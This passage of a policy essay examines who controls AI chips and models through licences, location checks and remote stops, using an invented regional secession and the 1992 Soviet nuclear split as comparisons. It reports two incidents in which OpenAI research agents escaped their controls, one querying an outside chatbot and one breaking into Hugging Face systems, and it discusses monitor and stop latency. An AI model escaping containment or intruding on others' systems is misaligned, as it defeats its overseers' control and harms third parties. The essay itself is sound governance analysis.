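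A host in a dispute with NVIDIA could presumably remove the program. NVIDIA would then be unable to monitor the chips and could refuse to sell more, but the existing ones would keep working. When it announced the tool, NVIDIA said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking or kill switches. It had gone further in August 2025, saying in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that GPUs should not have kill switches at all.

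*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a claim by China's cyber regulator that NVIDIA's chips could be located and shut down remotely. The quotation contains no technical evidence, and both the regulator and NVIDIA had obvious interests in the matter. Still, the accusation shows that a government may object to a foreign-controlled shutdown switch before anyone has established that it exists.

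Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Bloomberg's reporters saw the November measures as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. NVIDIA announced the measures the day before its chief executive was due to face Congress about chips reaching China.

CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Inventory management tools were among those that were not secure enough. NVIDIA describes part of Fleet Intelligence as an inventory function, although its attestation may partly address the security concern. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier study by the Institute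 for AI Policy and Strategy, also found the timing method feasible and fairly cheap. Feldgoise still thinks timed signals have serious limitations and wants inspections to follow up the leads they produce.

Congress may require some kind of location check. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. The mechanism is meant to reveal whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and Commerce could choose on-site audits instead of timed signals. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that a host with advance notice of "periodic" audits can move the evidence. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the bill would probably be added to the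 Senate's annual defence bill. Negotiations were still going on in mid-November.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to questions about his account. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate, and the licence would be checked before the GPU could connect. Of these measures, only Foster's planned bill would give somebody in Washington a power comparable to holding the unlocking codes.

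The United States mostly imposes its terms on data centres abroad before the chips arrive. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. International Business Times' *US Moves To Block China's Remote Access To Nvidia Chips* (2026) mentions additional licensing requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. These licences cover shipping the chips, not running them. After delivery, Washington can threaten to refuse the next shipment or prosecute the company, but the rule does not give it a way to switch off the data centre.

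OpenAI has a working central system for stopping its own models, which it describes in *Control Room*. The system is connected to all the company's research jobs in which a model produces output, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company contains and monitors its models from training to release.

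日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the two documents, explains that the 35-second delay occurs because the computers briefly store the result of their last permission check. They can keep working until that result expires. This amounts to a very short licence, although OpenAI does not present it as one and is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The decision to intervene can take much longer than the stop itself. On 20 September an OpenAI research agent got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese report, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Because OpenAI both hosted the agent and held the keys, its system is good evidence that a central stop is technically possible inside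 one company, but only weak evidence that a supplier could stop a customer's machines in another country against the customer's will.

### An invented secession

In an invented case, a federation uses one AI model to run police dispatch and pay benefits in a region of two million people. The data centre is in the region, and regional employees operate it. It stores the model's weights in encrypted form, and its chips decrypt them only with a valid offline licence. The federal interior ministry in the capital renews the licence on the first of each month and installs an update every few weeks. On 10 June the region declares independence.

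The case depends on a lock in the chips that the region cannot quickly break, and the industry has not shown it can build one. If the licence check were ordinary software, the region's programmers might remove it within days.

| | The region | The capital |
|---|---|---|
| Can start | Any task the model can do, until 1 July; other models on the same chips after that | Nothing at the site, unless it can still install updates |
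| Can stop | The whole service at once, by cutting the power; updates, by cutting the connection | The model on 1 July, by not renewing |
| Can wait out | The first three weeks, and longer if it finds a replacement | The first three weeks, and then whatever harm the public will tolerate |

The region must first decide whether to keep the system connected to the capital. If the connection stays open, the ministry can repair security faults, but it can also change how the system handles calls. The region would probably disconnect the system the same day. The ministry cannot withdraw the June licence, which still works because the chips accepted it on 1 June and need no outside contact until July.

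The region therefore has full use of the model for three weeks, while the capital can only wait for the licence to expire. If regional leaders had thought about this, they would have declared independence on 2 June and gained another eight days. With similar foresight, the ministry would have issued shorter licences. If it had required a live check every 35 seconds, it could have stopped police dispatch within a minute of the declaration, and the region could not have disconnected the line without stopping the service.

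The region spends June preparing for July. Benefits are the easier problem. If officials have a list of claimants and last month's payments, they can send the same amounts again, which will be right for most people and wrong for those whose circumstances have changed. Above all, the region needs a copy of the records that the capital cannot lock. Dispatch is harder because somebody has to decide about each new call. The region can bring back retired dispatchers and test an openly published model on the same chips, but it must do this while the emergency lines are busy.

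On 1 July the ministry has to renew the licence or let it lapse. If it lapses, ambulances and patrol cars may arrive late, and people the capital still claims as its citizens may die. If the ministry renews it for a month, the region gains a month to finish its replacement. The ministry might offer a week at a time in return for concessions, a staged exchange like that of warheads for fuel in 1994. The region would accept unless its own system was ready.

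Moscow, by contrast, could withhold the launch codes from Kyiv for years without harming anyone in Ukraine, because no Ukrainian needed to launch a missile. Its bargaining position on maintenance also improved with time, since the warheads were ageing and Ukraine could not service them. In the invented case, the capital's power is greatest in the first days of July and mostly gone once the region has a replacement. This gives the capital a reason to act quickly and the region a reason to agree to slow talks.

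The region also does not have to get past the lock, because it can leave the encrypted weights where they are and run another system. The service might be worse, but the region would have control. Ukraine had no other warheads, so it would have needed to get past the Russian locks.

If the chips are American, a third government could complicate matters. An exporter originally shipped them to the federation, and they may now be in a new country without having moved. Location checks based on timed signals can detect a chip smuggled across a border, but they would show these chips in their expected place because only the border has changed. Officials in Washington would presumably have to decide which government they regarded as the customer, much as they had to decide in 1992 which republics had inherited START.

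### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The Soviet case is a good guide to what the host can do, because the region, like Ukraine, can keep inspectors out and delay removal until it gets money or promises. The mistrust would also be similar. If the region's engineers took a chip apart, the ministry could not tell whether they were trying to block its updates or to run the model without its permission, and Russia would have had the same difficulty judging the intentions of engineers in Kharkiv.

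The comparison fails most clearly because AI weights can be copied. After Ukraine's last warheads left by train, it had none. If an administrator in the region ever obtained the unencrypted weights, they could copy them onto a few disks and leave the original in place, so returning the original would not show that the region had kept no copy. Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count, which is why START limited missiles and bombers. Inspectors can count an AI system's chips, so an agreement could cover how much computing the region has, but not reliably which models it has kept.

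AI systems also differ from missiles in that they may be used every day. Soviet designers could favour negative control because a missile that stays in its silo does no immediate harm. OpenAI can let a failure of its control system stop research jobs for the same reason. A police force needs a system that keeps working when its controls fail. An outage can do harm even without a dispute between the parties. Newsroom America mentions a worldwide Microsoft outage in 2026 that forced traders to do business by phone and fax. A police force that had dismissed its dispatchers and thrown away its maps might have no such fallback.

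A weapon should therefore stop working when permission lapses, but a dispatch system should keep doing its basic job, perhaps without new features, while people argue about the licence. This weakens the capital's leverage, but a government should not want to depend on a threat to leave emergency calls unanswered.

Kravchuk's veto also depended on a general willing to consult him, whereas an obedient model consults only the people its designers specified. Software could make a veto stronger by refusing to act on certain orders without a signature from the regional government, the "blocking button" that Kravchuk never got. But anyone who could install an update could remove the requirement, without involving a general who might hesitate.

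People in the Soviet system could decline to follow a mistaken instruction, as officers at most of the missile command centres did with the false alert order of the 1970s. If every region in the federation used the same AI model, it would probably respond the same way everywhere, so an improper order that worked in one region would work in all of them.

A group attempting a coup through the dispatch system would need fewer willing officials than one that had to persuade dispatchers in every city. It would still need police officers, who could refuse when they arrived and saw what they had to do. The benefits system offers less protection. If the software pays claimants directly, a small group could stop payments to an opposition district without needing officials to handle the individual cases. This suggests that payments, like policing, should depend on people who can refuse to carry out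 an order.

It is also an assumption that the model will obey, and OpenAI's experience gives reason to doubt it. In July 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, one of its research models escaped the controls on a security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Ukraine and Russia argued over who could command the warheads, but neither had to worry that a warhead would leave the depot on its own. In the invented case, both governments might want a model stopped even if they disagreed about everything else, but a region that had cut the connection in June would no longer have the capital's monitoring.

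No treaty determines who inherits an AI system, and none rules out new claimants as the NPT does for nuclear weapons. The federation and the region could rely only on their constitution, their contracts and whatever claims other countries chose to recognise. If a private company issued the licences, its lawyers might have to decide which government was the customer before diplomats settled the question.

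### Four arrangements

The governments of 1992 considered or tried several ways of dividing control. The table applies four of them to the invented case.

| Arrangement | Nuclear example | In the invented case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole heir | Russia | The capital alone issues licences and updates | One office can cut off or redirect any region |
| Two keys | Nazarbaev's "dual control" | Both governments must sign each renewal | Either can stop the service |
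| Regional veto | Kravchuk's oral code | The capital writes updates, and the region can refuse them | Repairs may come late, and the lock must be one both sides trust |
| Paid removal | Warheads for reactor fuel | The region gives up chips and weights for money or a new service | Nobody can prove that the region kept no copy |

One reason to keep the keys in the capital is to prevent dangerous systems from spreading. If the dispatch service uses a general model that can also break into computer networks, a region with an unlocked copy could attack its neighbours or sell the model. Each new state would be another possible source of leaks. James Baker wanted a single authority over Soviet weapons for similar reasons. A central office could also stop a faulty model in every region at once, and the escape in July shows why somebody might need to.

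The case against central authentication is that whoever holds the keys can command every region. Through its keys and updates, the capital can directly affect daily life, including who receives a pension, whereas Moscow could use its nuclear codes only to launch missiles. This matters even if no region tries to secede. A minister could threaten to delay a renewal during a budget dispute, or change the rules for benefits before an election. Anyone who stole the signing key could do the same.

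Central control is easier to justify for dangerous capabilities than for public services. A dispatch model does not need to write malicious software, so the federal government could give the region a smaller model that cannot. It could then keep strict control of the dangerous model while the region held its own keys to the dispatch service. If the federal government insists on using one powerful model for everything, it is using the need to prevent attacks to justify control over the police.

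Requiring two governments to agree suits weapons because it makes a launch less likely, but it suits services less well because requiring both to renew a dispatch licence makes an interruption more likely. Suppose each office independently fails to sign on time in one month out of a hundred. If both must sign, the service stops in about 2 per cent of months, or once every four years. If there are three offices and any two can renew, it stops in about 0.03 per cent of months, or once in 280 years.

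The calculation covers accidents but not disputes in which the two governments deliberately withhold their signatures. In a dispute, the holder of the third key decides. A court might do this well if both sides trusted it, but one that was neutral about the region's independence would be hard to find. The Commonwealth's joint command, which was joint mostly in name, is a discouraging precedent.

A regional veto over updates looks more promising for the invented case because it protects the region against the most serious interference and does not let either government stop the service by doing nothing. The capital could also keep some oversight, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that designers could set up offline licensing to give the verifying party "visibility but not veto power". The ministry would see what was running on the chips, as an arms inspector sees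 what is in a silo, but could not turn it off.

Both sides would need to trust the equipment that enforced this, which they could not yet do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the security problems of such chips as severe and unsolved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses one possible solution, which is to seal a secure processor that both parties trust beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. It estimates that development would take one or two years, and that manufacturing the devices and fitting them to existing chips would take another year. In some designs, the chip would destroy itself if tampered with. That might be acceptable in a research laboratory, but in the region a false alarm would destroy the computers that answer emergency calls.

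Paid removal would work for the chips, since officials could count them as they left. It could also proceed in stages, with some chips leaving each time another police district moved to a new system. For the weights, officials would have to take the region's word that it had kept no copy. Ukraine could send away its warheads before it had anything to replace them, but the region would need a working dispatch service before it gave up the old one. If the replacement also ran on a licence from the capital, the region would still depend on the capital after selling its machines.

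The federation could reasonably use central or shared keys for models that could do great harm and leave police dispatch and benefits systems under local control. It would then have to decide which systems were dangerous. A capital that could keep the keys to any "dangerous" AI would have a reason to define the word broadly, as Moscow had with "strategic" forces in 1992.
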